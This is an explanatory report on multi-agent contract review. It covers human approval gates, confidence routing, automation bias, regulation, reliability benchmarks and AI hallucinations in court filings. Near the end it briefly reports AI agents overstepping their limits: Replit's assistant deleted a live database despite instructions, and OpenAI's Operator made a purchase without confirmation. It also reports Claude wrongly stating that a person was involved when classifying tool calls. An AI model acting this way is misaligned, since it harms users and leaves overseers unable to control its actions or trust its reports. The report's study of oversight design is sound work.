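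Developers also need to test reviewers on the extractor's own errors, because a reviewer that catches nearly every planted error may do worse on these. On the same 42 designs, Mahmud's models missed 28 of 504 real errors made by other language models but only 9 of 504 inserted by software. The test set should also include correct entries, because a reviewer that rejected everything would catch every error.

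Li and colleagues built OptArgus to find hallucinations in mathematical models of business problems. A coordinating agent sends each case to specialists in different kinds of error, and fixed rules then remove duplicates and rank the remaining findings. The researchers compared OptArgus with a single agent that used the same language model, DeepSeek-V3.2, and the same list of possible errors, but did the whole check in one call.

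| Test | Single agent | OptArgus |
|---|---|---|
| 484 correct cases: no fault reported | 48.3% | 85.3% |
| 1,266 cases with one planted error: exact type ranked first | 33.9% | 40.3% |
| 6,292 real model outputs: F1 score for detecting a hallucination | 0.521 | 0.617 |

F1 combines precision and recall in one number, with 1 as the best score. The single agent reported errors in more than half of the correct cases, and OptArgus in about one in seven. OptArgus also did better on the cases that contained errors, so its lower false-alarm rate wasn't just a result of reporting fewer errors overall.

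The comparison doesn't show that dividing the work among specialists caused the improvement. OptArgus made more model calls, and the researchers found, by testing its parts separately, that its ranking rules and the tuning of its specialists also contributed. A single agent with the same rules might narrow the gap. The scoring is stronger than in the two commercial papers because experts labelled the cases, but the researchers built both systems and the benchmark and had not released the data. Mathematical models also have a more definite structure than contracts, so specialists for "objective" and "constraint" errors have no obvious counterpart in a supply agreement.

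There is less evidence on false alarms in ordinary documents. *Leveraging LLMs to Streamline the Review of Public Funding Applications* (2025) describes a test on about 7,000 checks from 200 applications, and counts false alarms separately. On average, 76% of the checks needed no further work from a person. That figure includes some wrong results that a person could recognise at a glance, such as a false alarm about capital letters. A lawyer would need longer to dismiss a false claim that a clause doesn't qualify.

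Developers can require a reviewer to support its objection with evidence. Jin and Chen propose running tests on both the original program and the reviewer's corrected version to see whether the correction was needed. Contracts have no such tests, but the schema could require the reviewer to quote the words in the contract, or in the lawyers' request, that show an entry is wrong. A program can then check that the quoted words exist and keep the entry on the list if they don't.

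## Human approval and review

When the reviewer agent rejects a contract's entries for the third time, the state machine for the buyer's request sends the contract to a lawyer. This is an approval gate, where the run stops until a person accepts, corrects or rejects the result.

Spot checks, monitoring and audits don't make the system wait for a person's approval. In a spot check, a lawyer reads a sample of the entries, perhaps one in ten, and the rest go into the report unread. Monitoring means watching a system while it runs, so that someone can step in if, say, an agent keeps requesting a tool it isn't allowed to use. In an audit, someone reads the logs after delivery to find out what the agents did and who approved it. All three can show developers how often a system goes wrong, but only a gate has a person review every result it covers before it reaches the people who will rely on it.

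An approval gate also needs a rule for when the reviewer doesn't respond. If the lawyer is on holiday and the program accepts the entries after 24 hours, the gate only delays them. IMDA recommends that the software deny an action by default when it can't reach a human supervisor.

### Where to put the gates

Approval takes the least time before the plan runs, because the lawyer has only a page or so to read. She should see her own request next to the plan, the list of files the agents will open, and any choice they made on an unclear point, such as leaving out 20 expired contracts. She could then notice in a minute that the agents were about to search only customer contracts. IMDA suggests letting the person edit a plan instead of only accepting or rejecting it.

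An approval gate before a finding enters the report takes more of her time. For section 14.2 of contract 112, she needs the quotation, an image of the signed page, the definition of "Transfer", any amendments and any objection from the reviewer agent. The image lets her catch errors in the stored text, such as "80 days" where the page has "30 days". IMDA advises keeping approval requests short, without long logs or raw data. The agent's explanation is a poor substitute for the page because, as IMDA warns, a model's written reasoning may not accurately describe what it did.

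The last place for human approval is before anything leaves the organisation. Suppose an agent drafts a letter asking the target's largest customer to consent to the purchase. Nobody can recall the letter once it is sent, and it might reveal a confidential deal. IMDA lists sending communications among the irreversible actions that may need approval. The approver has to see the recipient, the attachments and the exact text, because a summary could omit a damaging sentence.

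Too many approval requests can tire reviewers. IMDA describes how the technology company Tencent matches approval requirements to risk in its coding assistant, CodeBuddy. By default, CodeBuddy can read files without approval but needs it to change a file, run a command or make a network request. Permission to change files expires at the end of the session. When CodeBuddy proposes a complex command, it explains the effects in plain language. Similarly, agents in a contract system could open any of the 300 contracts without approval but need it to add to the report or send a message.

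### Routing by confidence

Suppose the agents return one finding for each of the 300 contracts, either a change-of-control clause or "not found", and 15 of these findings are wrong. The lawyer has time to check 60, so the program sends her the 60 with the lowest confidence scores. She catches 90% of the errors she sees. If the 60 findings contain *k* errors, then on average

errors left = 15 − 0.9*k*

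With nine errors among the 60, about seven remain after the lawyer's review. If the program had picked the 60 at random, the lawyer would have done the same amount of work, but the 60 would have contained about three errors, and about 12 would remain.

| Errors among the 60 findings | Left if she catches 90% | Left if she catches 50% |
|---|---|---|
| 15 (the score finds them all) | 1.5 | 7.5 |
| 9 | 6.9 | 10.5 |
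| 3 (random choice) | 12.3 | 13.5 |
| 1 (the score misleads) | 14.1 | 14.5 |

Sending the lowest-scoring findings to the lawyer catches more errors than random selection only if wrong findings tend to score lower than correct ones. The scores don't have to be accurate probabilities, because routing uses only their order. But if the reader agent misreads a blurred scan, the extractor may be very confident in a wrong answer, and the lawyer will never see that finding. With enough errors like this, random selection would catch more.

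Checking all 300 findings could leave more errors than carefully checking the right 60. To finish in the same time, the lawyer would have to work five times as fast, and she would leave more errors if her catch rate fell below 54% (15 − 0.54 × 15 = 6.9 errors left).

She could also test the score by checking a random sample of the other 240 findings. In the nine-error case, 15% of the findings sent to her are wrong, compared with 2.5% of the rest. If the score were useless, both figures would be about 5%. A sample of 40 would miss all six remaining errors about a third of the time, so a firm would need to combine results from several reviews.

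### Whether a human gate makes the system safe

Human checking is already the usual safeguard, and Pan and colleagues found that 74% of deployed systems rely on it for evaluation. It is meant to stop wrong findings by having a competent person look at each one before anyone acts on it. This assumes that the reviewer has time to check, knows the subject, sees the source and isn't swayed by a well-written answer. If any of these assumptions fails, the reviewer will still sign the report, but it will contain more errors.

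#### Time

Few researchers have measured how long checking takes. *For the record*, a review of systems that draft clinical notes from recorded consultations, reports that clinicians in simulations needed an average of 4.5 minutes to edit each draft. If checking a contract finding took as long, the lawyer would need 4.5 hours for 60 findings and 22.5 hours for all 300.

Checking the "not found" answers would take far longer. To confirm that 254 of the contracts have no change-of-control clause, she would have to read them in full, which would take 76 hours at 18 pages per contract and one minute per page. *For the record* also notes that omissions in draft notes are particularly hard to spot.

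Review can use up much of the time that a system saves. IMDA includes a case in which Cyber Sierra's agents fill in a security questionnaire in 15 minutes, a task that used to take more than 100 hours. If the questionnaire had 300 questions and a person took two minutes to check each answer, checking would take ten hours. That is still a large saving, but a manager who had planned for 15 minutes would have left no time for checking. The savings are less clear for AI-drafted replies to patients. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* covers 35 studies of such replies. In trials in real clinics, nearly all drafts needed editing and objective time savings were inconsistent, although many clinicians felt less burdened.

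Time pressure may make reviewers' errors worse without making them more common. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), medical experts estimated the share of tumour cells in tissue images, first alone and then with advice from an AI system. In 67 of 560 assisted assessments, the experts followed advice that contradicted their first estimate and moved to the other side of a 25% threshold. This corrected a mistake in 29 cases and replaced a correct judgement with a wrong one in the other 38, or about 7% of all assisted assessments. That rate was the same under time pressure, but the estimates were further from the truth. 7% is probably too low as a measure of how easily wrong advice misled the experts, because the advice was right in many of the 560 assessments.

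#### Knowledge of the subject

Automation bias is the habit of trusting a machine's output too much and discounting evidence against it. *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI*, a statement from the country's digital ministry (MDDI), links this bias to systems that have performed reliably in the past.

*Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of correct ratings fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced radiologists and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones.

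Expertise therefore helped, but even the most experienced radiologists gave a wrong rating more than half the time. The study predates current language models, and real products may be wrong less often than 12 times in 40. But a lower error rate would not necessarily protect a lawyer, because a long run of correct findings could make her trust the next one. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* also reports that non-specialists and junior trainees agree with wrong AI output more often. A law firm that has its newest lawyers do the checking should expect them to catch fewer errors.

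#### Sight of the source

Citations should help reviewers by letting them compare an answer with its evidence. *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 46 dermatology doctors from 21 countries. Each doctor answered 16 questions alone, then saw an answer and its sources from CORA, a retrieval system running on Llama 4 Scout. The doctors judged whether each source supported CORA's answer and could then change their own.

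Average accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. The doctors corrected 110 wrong answers and changed 23 correct ones to wrong ones. The table covers the cases in which CORA disagreed with the doctor and one of them was right.

| In the doctor's judgement, CORA's sources | Doctor adopted a correct answer from CORA | Doctor resisted a wrong answer from CORA |
|---|---|---|
| Supported its answer | 93 of 121 (77%) | 8 of 23 (35%) |
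| Did not support its answer | 17 of 50 (34%) | 23 of 25 (92%) |

When the doctors thought a source supported CORA's wrong answer, they gave up their own correct one in 15 of 23 cases. This doesn't establish that an apparently supportive citation changed their minds, because the numbers are small and the researchers did not assign the supporting sources at random. Some questions may have been more confusing, which could have led doctors both to misread the source and to accept the wrong answer.

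The contract review has a similar weakness. A lawyer can easily check that a quotation matches the page, but if the extractor copies section 14.2 correctly and misstates who may terminate, the quotation could make the false reading more convincing. Across both rows of the table, the doctors kept 65% of their correct answers when CORA was wrong. Even if the lawyer would have judged every finding correctly by herself, keeping only 65% of her correct answers on the nine errors sent to her would leave about nine of the original 15 errors instead of seven.

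#### Polished text

Fluent writing could plausibly make readers less careful, but *Augmentation or erosion?* notes that none of the studies it identified tested this directly. The radiologists in Dratsch and colleagues' experiment over-relied on a machine that showed them only a suggested category, so people can over-rely on a machine even when it produces no persuasive prose.

#### Evidence in favour of human review

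The evidence on automation bias is more mixed than these experiments suggest. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found nine studies with evidence of the bias and four without. The four all tested experts on tasks that fitted their work. Many of the nine paid people online to judge matters in which they had no stake, such as whether a criminal would reoffend, whereas a lawyer who has to sign a report has much more reason to check it.

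Review can also remove a large share of errors. *For the record* cites a reduction in clinically significant errors from 63.6% to 7.8% after people reviewed notes produced by speech recognition. That supports requiring human review, although the remaining errors would still matter to patients. A misrecognized word is also a different kind of error from a misinterpreted clause, and may be easier to notice.

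### Making it easier to disagree with the machine

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people labelled data with AI suggestions. They were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion when this meant extra work, or when they had a more favourable view of AI. So if the lawyer can accept a finding with one click but must type a reason to reject it, the review screen would encourage her to accept. For high-risk actions, IMDA suggests asking for a written justification for both approval and rejection.

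*Trusting the Tool* (2026) summarises research on two other ways to reduce over-reliance. Explanations help when checking the machine's answer is easy compared with doing the task alone, but can otherwise increase over-reliance. Asking people to decide before they see the recommendation also helps. In the contract review, the lawyer could read section 14.2 and record her own verdict before the screen shows the extractor's. This takes longer, so a firm might reserve it for the largest customers' contracts. People may still over-rely on the machine, as the doctors in the study by Chanda and colleagues did when they gave up correct answers they had already recorded.

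Organisations can also monitor their reviewers. IMDA recommends tracking how often reviewers reject or change a result and how long they take. A lawyer who approves 60 findings in ten minutes has spent an average of ten seconds on each and can't have read the clauses. A low rejection rate is harder to interpret, because it could mean either careless approval or an accurate system. Planting known errors would help distinguish the two. If a firm secretly altered 20 findings and the lawyer caught 18, it would have a rough estimate of the share of errors she catches. The firm would have to restore the altered findings before the report went out.

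### What the rules require

Few of the rules on AI and human review bind the people who run document systems. Some of the best-known texts are advisory, and some of the binding ones don't yet apply.

| Text | Whom it binds | When it applies |
|---|---|---|
| American Bar Association Formal Opinion 512 | Nobody by itself, but it interprets model rules that bind lawyers in the form their state has adopted | Since July 2024 |
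| EU AI Act, Article 14 | Providers of high-risk AI systems | From December 2027 or August 2028, depending on the system |
| FINRA Rule 3110 | US brokerage firms that belong to FINRA, the industry's self-regulatory body | Now |
| Guidelines from the Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS) | No institution in the way a statute would; they set expectations for every financial institution MAS supervises | In two stages, from October 2027 |
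| IMDA's framework for agents | Nobody; it is voluntary guidance | Current version published in May 2026 |

#### Lawyers

Business Law Today's *ABA Ethics Opinion on Generative AI Offers Useful Framework* describes Opinion 512 as a useful compilation that doesn't bind lawyers. The underlying duties of competence and supervision are binding once a state has adopted them, and courts have punished lawyers who filed citations that a model invented. Under the opinion, the amount of independent review required depends on the tool and the task, and not every output needs a full check.

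One of the committee's examples is close to the buyer's request. A lawyer who uses an AI tool to summarise many long contracts may not have to read them all if she has already checked its summaries of a smaller set by hand and found them accurate. This is sensible, but a small test can miss errors. If the tool were wrong on 15 of 300 contracts, a lawyer who tested it on 50 of them would find no errors about 6% of the time. A test on contracts from another deal would be even weaker evidence.

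#### The European Union

Article 14 requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. The overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret and override its output, and stop the system. They must also be able to stay aware of automation bias, a problem that few laws mention by name. Article 26 requires organisations that use such systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

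These duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but an amending regulation that took effect on 27 July postponed them. According to The National Law Review, the new date is 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems in areas such as employment, education, credit assessment and law enforcement. The date is 2 August 2028 for systems built into products that EU safety legislation covers, such as medical devices, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*.

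A law firm's review of commercial contracts for a company purchase probably falls outside these categories, so Article 14 would not require a gate. A bank's use of agents to read loan applicants' documents and assess their creditworthiness would be covered, because credit assessment is a listed use.

#### Financial regulators

FINRA's rules apply whether or not a firm uses AI. Rule 3110 requires each member firm to have a reasonably designed supervisory system that suits its business. FINRA's *GenAI*, part of its 2026 oversight report, finds that the most common use of generative AI among its members is summarising documents and extracting information from them. On agents, it lists only matters that firms "may wish to consider", including where to put a person in the loop and how to track what agents do. FINRA's *Emerging Trend in GenAI* adds that agents may lack the transparency and predictability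 that traditional supervision assumes. A firm could break Rule 3110 by supervising an agent badly, but FINRA has not prescribed an approval gate.

MAS, Singapore's central bank and financial regulator, published its guidelines on AI risk management on 7 October 2026. The Business Times' *MAS rolls out AI risk management guidelines for Singapore’s financial sector* reports that they apply to all financial institutions and all forms of AI. Institutions should meet the expectations on governance and risk assessment from 7 October 2027, and the rest, including human oversight, by 7 October 2028. MAS can consider a breach of its guidelines when it assesses an institution, although a breach is not an offence in itself.

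MAS expects more review where the possible harm is greater. The Straits Times' *Financial institutions must remain accountable for use of third-party AI tools* explains that basic policies are enough for uses such as summarising internal meeting notes, whereas credit decisions and insurance underwriting need stricter controls. Institutions also remain accountable for AI supplied by other companies. In its consultation draft, MAS asked institutions to allow for automation bias and decision fatigue in human oversight, according to Mondaq's *Navigating AI Risk Management in Financial Institutions in Singapore*.

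MAS has yet to issue more specific guidance on agents and plans to consult the industry in 2027 on what would be useful. Allen & Gledhill's *MAS publishes white paper on safeguards for AI agents in finance* describes an industry proposal, developed under a MAS initiative, that covers how agents' actions are authorised, what triggers human oversight and what the system records at each decision. For now, a bank in Singapore that wants detailed advice on where to require human approval can use IMDA's voluntary framework.

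## How reliable these systems are in production

Developers usually report an AI system's average accuracy, measured by running each task once. A lawyer who depends on the system for one important purchase also needs to know whether it would give the same answer if she ran it again. Two systems with the same average accuracy can differ greatly in how consistent their answers are.

### Average accuracy and repeated runs

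If a system has a 90% chance of reading a contract correctly, and its runs are independent, it will be right in eight runs out of eight only 43% of the time (0.9⁸). *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* (2026) separates average accuracy from repeated success with a pair of measures. The researchers run each task *n* times and count the successes, cₓ, on each task x:

Pass^1 = the average of cₓ / n over all tasks

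Pass^n = the share of tasks for which cₓ = n

Pass^1 is ordinary average accuracy, while Pass^n gives credit only for tasks that succeed every time.

Two systems with the same average accuracy can have different Pass^n scores. Suppose two systems each read 100 contracts eight times. System A reads the same 90 correctly in every run and always gets the other ten wrong, perhaps because they are poor scans. System B has a 90% chance of reading any contract correctly in any run.

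| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Average accuracy | 90% | About 90% |
| Contracts read correctly in all eight runs | 90% | About 43% |
| Contracts read correctly in at least one run | 90% | Almost 100% |

A seller who quoted only the last row could make System B look nearly perfect.

System A is more consistent, but running it again may not expose its errors, because it could repeat the same wrong answer. Comparing runs would reveal most of System B's errors. But System A's developers can find out that it fails on poor scans and send those to a person, whereas System B could fail on any contract.

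A few successful runs are weak evidence that an agent is reliable. An agent that fails 10% of the time has a 59% chance of passing five runs in a row, and developers would need 29 runs to have a 95% chance of seeing it fail at least once. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026), which proposes a way to test agents, recommends extra runs where results vary or mistakes have greater consequences. It also recommends setting the minimum acceptable results before the runs begin. Otherwise, a developer could choose a pass mark that the agent has already met.

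### What five runs per task revealed

In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026, on two benchmarks. From GAIA, a test of general assistants, they took 165 tasks that require web browsing, file handling and multi-step reasoning. In τ-bench, agents handle simulated customer service requests and can issue refunds or change bookings. The team used 26 of its 50 airline tasks because other researchers had found errors in the other 24.

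They ran each task five times and calculated

C = the average of (2p − 1)² over all tasks

where p is the share of runs in which the agent succeeded on a task. Five successes out of five score 1, four score 0.36, and three score 0.04. Five failures out of five also score 1, because the agent behaved the same way every time, so the score is only useful alongside accuracy.

Consistency was low for all the models, and agents often failed on some attempts at tasks they could solve. The researchers set the temperature, which controls how random a model's word choice is, to zero where the model allowed it. They attribute the remaining variation to causes such as rounding in the model's calculations and the load on the provider's servers. A developer therefore can't make an extractor fully repeatable just by setting its temperature to zero.

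Reliability improved less than accuracy in newer models. A combined score for consistency, robustness and predictability rose only slightly over 24 months of releases, with moderate gains on τ-bench and hardly any on GAIA. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. The researchers suggest this is because larger models have more ways to solve a task and so vary more between runs.

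A combined score can hide a serious weakness. An agent with 0.95 for robustness, 0.95 for predictability and 0.5 for consistency would average 0.8. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* avoids this by keeping its measures separate. Rabanser and colleagues similarly left rule violations out of their combined score because an agent that behaves safely 99% of the time could still cause a catastrophe in the other 1%.

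Most agents coped well when the researchers deliberately made tools fail, but many did worse when GPT-4o rephrased the instructions without changing their meaning. The buyer's lawyers might therefore get one list if they asked for "every change-of-control clause" and a different one if they asked for "all clauses that a change of control triggers".

The study's results also matter for systems that send their least certain findings to a lawyer. This routing depends on discrimination, which is how well an agent's stated confidence separates its successes from its failures. Discrimination did not improve noticeably on GAIA, and it got worse in some of the newest models. Calibration, which is how well stated confidence matches the success rate, improved noticeably in recent models, but it isn't enough for routing. If a system reports 90% confidence in every finding and is right about 90% of them,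 it is perfectly calibrated, but the lawyer can't use its scores to decide which findings to check.

None of these figures is an error rate for contract review. Neither benchmark consists of document analysis, and the researchers used only one agent design for each. The results better support the narrower conclusion that a rise in average accuracy doesn't guarantee a similar rise in consistency.

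### Legal products compared with lawyers

The legal research edition of *VLAIR*, by the American evaluation company Vals AI, tested three specialist products (Alexi, Counsel Stack and Midpage) and ChatGPT on 200 questions about US law. Lawyers at a US firm answered the same questions without generative AI. Other law firms supplied the questions and reference answers. At least two lawyers or law librarians graded each answer without knowing its source. The AI answers date from July 2025.

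Each answer received a weighted score:

Score = 0.5 × accuracy + 0.4 × quality of sources + 0.1 × presentation

The four AI products averaged between 74% and 78%, and the lawyers averaged 69%. These scores cover sourcing and presentation as well as accuracy, so an accurate, well-presented answer with no usable source would score only 60%. On accuracy alone, the specialist products averaged 80%, the same as ChatGPT.

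The lawyers' lower average is good evidence that human work is not an error-free standard, but weaker evidence that the products were better at the job. Vals AI believes that lawyers write shorter answers, which may have left out elements the graders were looking for, and notes that the lawyers got fewer zeros. The lawyers also did better on four of the ten types of question, and seemed to have an advantage where the work required context or judgement.

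The report's margins between the AI products and the lawyers are hard to reconcile with its averages. The AI products' average beat the lawyers on 75% of the questions, reportedly by 31 percentage points, and the lawyers led by nine points where they did better. Those margins would give the AI products an overall lead of about 21 points (0.75 × 31 − 0.25 × 9), but the reported averages differ by only five to nine points. Vals AI may have calculated the margins on a different basis, so the averages are safer to use.

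The results also suggest that restricting sources can improve their quality without improving accuracy. Legal products, which often search only their own databases, scored six points higher than ChatGPT on source quality but no higher on accuracy. ChatGPT, which searches the web by default, had better sources on questions that needed the latest information. Because these are different products from different companies, the restriction may not explain all of these differences.

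The buyer wants every change-of-control clause. One question in the test, which asked for a survey of the law in all 50 states, required similar completeness, and every participant struggled with it. Counsel Stack timed out, and Alexi gave an incomplete summary from a secondary source. ChatGPT and the lawyers gave correct and complete answers but cited only a handful of public sources. One question is too few to show how often systems fail at such tasks, and Vals AI expects a workflow built to search each state in turn to do much better.

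The companies could see their results before deciding whether to appear in the report. Artificial Lawyer's *Vals Legal AI Research Eval* (2025) says that at least one major vendor took part and then kept its results private. The published scores may therefore be better than those of legal products in general. Vals AI also discloses that at least one participant is its customer.

An earlier edition, from February 2025, tested tasks closer to document analysis. LawSites' *Legal AI Tools Show Promise in First-of-Its-Kind Benchmark Study* (2025) reports that it covered four tools and seven tasks, including extracting information from documents, summarising them and editing contracts. LexisNexis withdrew after the report was written. Law360's *Harvey Leads In Benchmarking Study Against Human Lawyers* reports that lawyers did better than the AI tools at editing contracts and at research on EDGAR,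 the US database of company filings. The tools beat the lawyers on easy cases but fell short on complex ones. Models have improved since then, so these results are poor evidence about current tools.

Neither edition measured a team of agents working through a collection of documents. In the legal research test, Vals AI sent each question as a single prompt and used none of the products' workflow features. It submitted every question at least three times, but the main results are averages and don't show what share of questions each product answered correctly every time.

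Developers' own figures are even harder to interpret. Engadget's *The AI industry wants models to assist in legal battles* (2026) reports that Anthropic claims a score of 90.9% for Claude Opus 4.7 on BigLaw Bench, a test of legal reasoning. The company's legal product also draws on outside databases through about 20 connectors, which could make it more accurate than the model alone, or less accurate if a search returns the wrong document. A firm deciding whether to use the product would need results for the whole system on documents like its own.

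### Errors that reached the courts

The best-documented incidents come from courts, because opponents and judges have a reason to check the citations in a filing. As reported, each case below involved a person who filed the output of a chatbot or research tool. These cases show how safeguards can break down, although they were not failures of agent teams.

In the trademark case Flycatcher v. Affable Avenue, a lawyer relied on AI to check AI output. Greenberg Traurig's *From Hallucination To Sanctions* (2026) recounts that 14 of the 60 cases cited in his brief did not exist. He had put the brief through three rounds of AI review, but neither he nor the AI had successfully compared each citation with its source, and he had never checked the citations himself. The judge entered a default judgment against his client in February 2026, and a decision in October made him liable for nearly $39,000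 in fees and costs.

*Courts cracking down on error-strewn AI-assisted legal briefs* (The Straits Times, 2026) describes a Louisiana injury case in which a law clerk found invented quotations in a draft. The lawyer asked Claude to correct them and filed the new version without reading it. The clerk had checked only the earlier draft. The judge then found seven quotations that either did not appear in the cited rulings or misrepresented them. The state machine for the contract review guards against such changes after review by locking entries once a lawyer has dealt with them.

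Another lawyer thought her tool had safeguards that it lacked. *Legal AI Can Fail Before It Answers*, a post on Brinsa's blog about chatbot failures, describes filings by the insurer State Farm's outside counsel that cited nonexistent authorities. The lawyer said she had believed the tool was connected to her firm's Westlaw subscription and checked citations internally. A source restriction and an automatic citation check might have caught the errors, but nobody had confirmed that either was in place.

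Tools with access to legal databases also appear in court decisions about AI hallucinations. Damien Charlotin, a French lawyer and data scientist, keeps a public database of these decisions. Its entries for late April 2026 include one invented case in a filing that involved Thomson Reuters' CoCounsel and three in another that involved Lexis+. Such entries don't always show which tool was at fault. In Fletcher v. Experian, a lawyer named two legal products among her sources, and the court did not determine which had produced the errors, according to Vaquill (2026), a company that sells legal data.

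Dechert's *AI Hallucinations Take Center Stage* (2026) describes the incident closest to document analysis, in which a federal judge in Mississippi issued a temporary order that cited a nonexistent appeal decision, misquoted the law at issue, misidentified the parties and attributed statements to fictitious people. A law clerk had used a generative AI tool, and the district court said the draft should never have entered the record. An appeals court removed the judge from the case in October 2026. The real parties and statements should have been in the court's files, so a program that compared the draft with those files could have caught several of the errors. Human review also failed to stop the draft from becoming an official order.

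Strong firms with their own policies also make these mistakes. Sullivan & Cromwell, one of the highest-earning American law firms, apologised to a New York judge in 2026 after opposing lawyers found errors in a bankruptcy filing. Engadget attributes all 42 errors to AI, while Mondaq's *Bad Lawyering, Or The Tech's Fault?* reports that AI was blamed for only some of them. Several lawyers quoted by Mondaq consider such incidents ordinary failures of quality control. That seems right about the final check, but it doesn't explain why the false material arose.

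Rabanser and colleagues mention some well-known incidents involving agents outside the courts. An AI assistant from the programming company Replit deleted a live database despite instructions not to. Those instructions were a soft constraint. A hard constraint would have been an account without permission to delete the database. OpenAI's Operator, an agent that uses a web browser, made a purchase without the user's confirmation, so its approval gate failed. Neither agent was analysing documents, but a document agent with permission to delete files or send messages could fail in the same way.

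### Why a count of cases is not an error rate

Charlotin's database has grown quickly:

| Date | Decisions worldwide | Reported by |
|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | 712 | Bloomberg Government |
| May 2026 | 1,398 | Charlotin |
| June 2026 | 1,600 | The Straits Times |
| 10 October 2026 | 2,184 | Vaquill |

The database covers decisions in which a court found or implied that someone had relied on invented material, plus a few in which AI use was alleged but not confirmed. Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025) reported that about 90% of the first 712 decisions dated from 2025. Of the 1,492 American entries in October, Vaquill counted 885 involving people representing themselves and 587 involving lawyers.

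A rate needs a denominator, which in this case would be the number of filings that people prepared with AI. Nobody knows that number. The count of recorded cases, N, depends on at least four things:

N = F × u × h × d

F is the number of filings, u is the share prepared with AI, h is the share of those that contain a hallucination, and d is the share of hallucinations that a court notices and writes about. Only h measures how often AI-assisted work goes wrong, but it combines the tool's mistakes with the lawyer's failure to catch them.

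Vaquill counted 14 American cases involving lawyers in 2024 and 207 in 2025, an almost fifteenfold rise. If five times as many lawyers had used AI and courts had become three times as likely to notice an error, the count would have risen about this much with no change in h, and it could have risen even if the tools had improved.

Without a count of AI-assisted filings, it is also easy to underestimate the problem. Social Science Space's *A Status Check on Hallucinated Case Law Incidents* (2026) notes that the 719 cases recorded at the time were a tiny share of American litigation. Dividing by all litigation would understate the error rate, because most of those filings may not have involved AI and courts surely missed some errors. The article also recognises that invented law is dangerous because some cases go undetected.

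Comparisons between tools have the same flaw. The Straits Times reports that the database suggests specialised legal tools are more reliable than mainstream chatbots, because chatbots appear in it more often. Vaquill found a named tool in only 117 of the 587 American lawyer cases. About 57 of these mention ChatGPT or another GPT model, and roughly 30 to 40 mention a product sold to lawyers. If lawyers used ChatGPT for about 1.6 times as many filings as they did legal products, the two would have similar rates of cases per filing (57 / 35 ≈ 1.6). Specialised tools may still be safer, but we can't tell from these counts without knowing how often lawyers use each kind of tool.

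Counts of sanctions depend on how "sanction" is defined. Mondaq reported in June 2026 that more than 460 of nearly 600 cases involving lawyers worldwide had led to professional sanctions. In October, Vaquill found 116 of 587 American cases marked as leading to sanctions. Differences between countries could explain some of the gap, but one count may also include fines and warnings that the other leaves out.

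Court cases are also a poor guide to which errors are most common. An opponent can establish within minutes that a cited case doesn't exist. But nobody outside a deal can inspect the buyer's contract review, and a clause missing from the report might come to light years later or never. Public incidents therefore include many invented citations and few omissions.

A court could estimate how often filings cite invented cases by drawing 1,000 filings at random and checking every citation. If 20 filings contained an invented case, the estimated rate would be 2%. To estimate the rate for AI-assisted filings, the court would also have to find out which lawyers had used AI. A company can estimate its own system's error rate more easily because it knows which documents its agents have read.

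### Whether users are relaxing the limits

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) has better data on total usage, because the company can observe its own product in use. The paper covers Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, and 998,481 tool calls that customers' systems made to Anthropic's models. By default, Claude Code asks the user to approve each action. Users with fewer than 50 sessions turned on full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions, while those who had reached 750 sessions did so in over 40%.

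Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for newer users. (A turn lasts from when Claude Code starts working until it stops.) Anthropic concludes that experienced users had moved from approving every action to watching the work and stepping in when necessary. This is plausible, but people who reach 750 sessions may have trusted the agent more from the start or do different work. The comparison therefore doesn't show how much any one person's habits changed.

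Between October 2025 and January 2026, the 99.9th percentile of the agent's turn length rose from under 25 minutes to over 45, before declining somewhat. The rise was smooth across new model releases, so Anthropic doubts that better models were the only cause. The median turn stayed at around 45 seconds, and the change was concentrated among the agent's most ambitious users.

Of the tool calls from customers' systems, 80% came from agents that appeared to have at least one safeguard, such as restricted permissions, and 73% appeared to involve a person in some way. Only 0.8% of the actions seemed irreversible. Human involvement fell from 87% of tool calls on the simplest tasks to 67% on the most complex ones, perhaps because approving every step becomes impractical as the number of steps grows. Claude made these classifications, and the researchers found that it sometimes reported human involvement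 where there was none, so the true shares of calls involving a person are probably lower.

These results may not carry over to contracts. Software engineering accounted for nearly half of the tool calls and for most of Claude Code's use. Anthropic notes that an agent's output in law, medicine or finance may be harder to check than code, so users' trust in agents could grow more slowly there. One group of tool calls retrieved patients' medical records. On scales from 1 to 10, Claude rated this group 4.4 for risk, among the highest, but only 3.2 for autonomy.

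Anthropic uses its findings to argue that regulators should not require a person to approve every action, because this would create friction without necessarily making agents safer. The company sells agents and would benefit from lighter rules, but its data do support the view that experienced programmers prefer to monitor and intervene. However, a lawyer watching an agent review a contract would not notice a missing clause unless she had also read the contract, so having her approve the finished entries remains more useful than letting her interrupt.

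### Whether limits make systems more reliable

Pan and colleagues found that deployed agents mostly work within tight limits, but this does not establish that the limits made them fit to deploy. Anthropic's internal figures could suggest that agents can succeed more often with less human intervention. From August to December 2025, Claude Code's success rate on employees' hardest tasks doubled, while the average number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3. However, Claude judged which tasks had succeeded, and Anthropic was reporting on its own product.

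Neither pattern establishes a cause. Improvements to the model or the product could have raised the success rate and reduced the need to intervene. Organisations may also give more freedom to systems that have performed well and restrict those that have failed. Restricted systems could then look less reliable than less restricted ones even if every restriction improved reliability.

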